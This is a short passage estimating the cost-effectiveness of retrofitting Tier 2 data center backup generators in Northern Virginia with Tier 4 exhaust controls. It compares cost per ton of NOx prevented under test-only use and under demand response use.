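Retrofitting Tier 2 generators with Tier 4 exhaust controls would keep their long running time and cut NOx and soot by up to about 85 percent. Costs probably vary a lot from site to site, and the value of a retrofit depends on how often the generator runs.

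A typical data center generator in Northern Virginia now emits about as much in a year as it would in five hours at full load. At that rate, retrofitting a 2.5 MW unit that emits at the Tier 2 limit would prevent about 1.5 tons of NOx and hydrocarbons over 20 years. Each $100,000 of retrofit cost would therefore add about $65,000 to the cost per ton prevented. If the same generator also ran at full load for 50 hours a year to support the grid, that figure would fall to about $6,000.

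Retrofits are therefore hard to justify for engines that run only in tests and occasional outages, except perhaps beside a school or homes. They make much more sense for generators whose owners expect to use them for demand response. For the other engines, treated vegetable oil is an easier way to reduce soot, though it does little about NOx.
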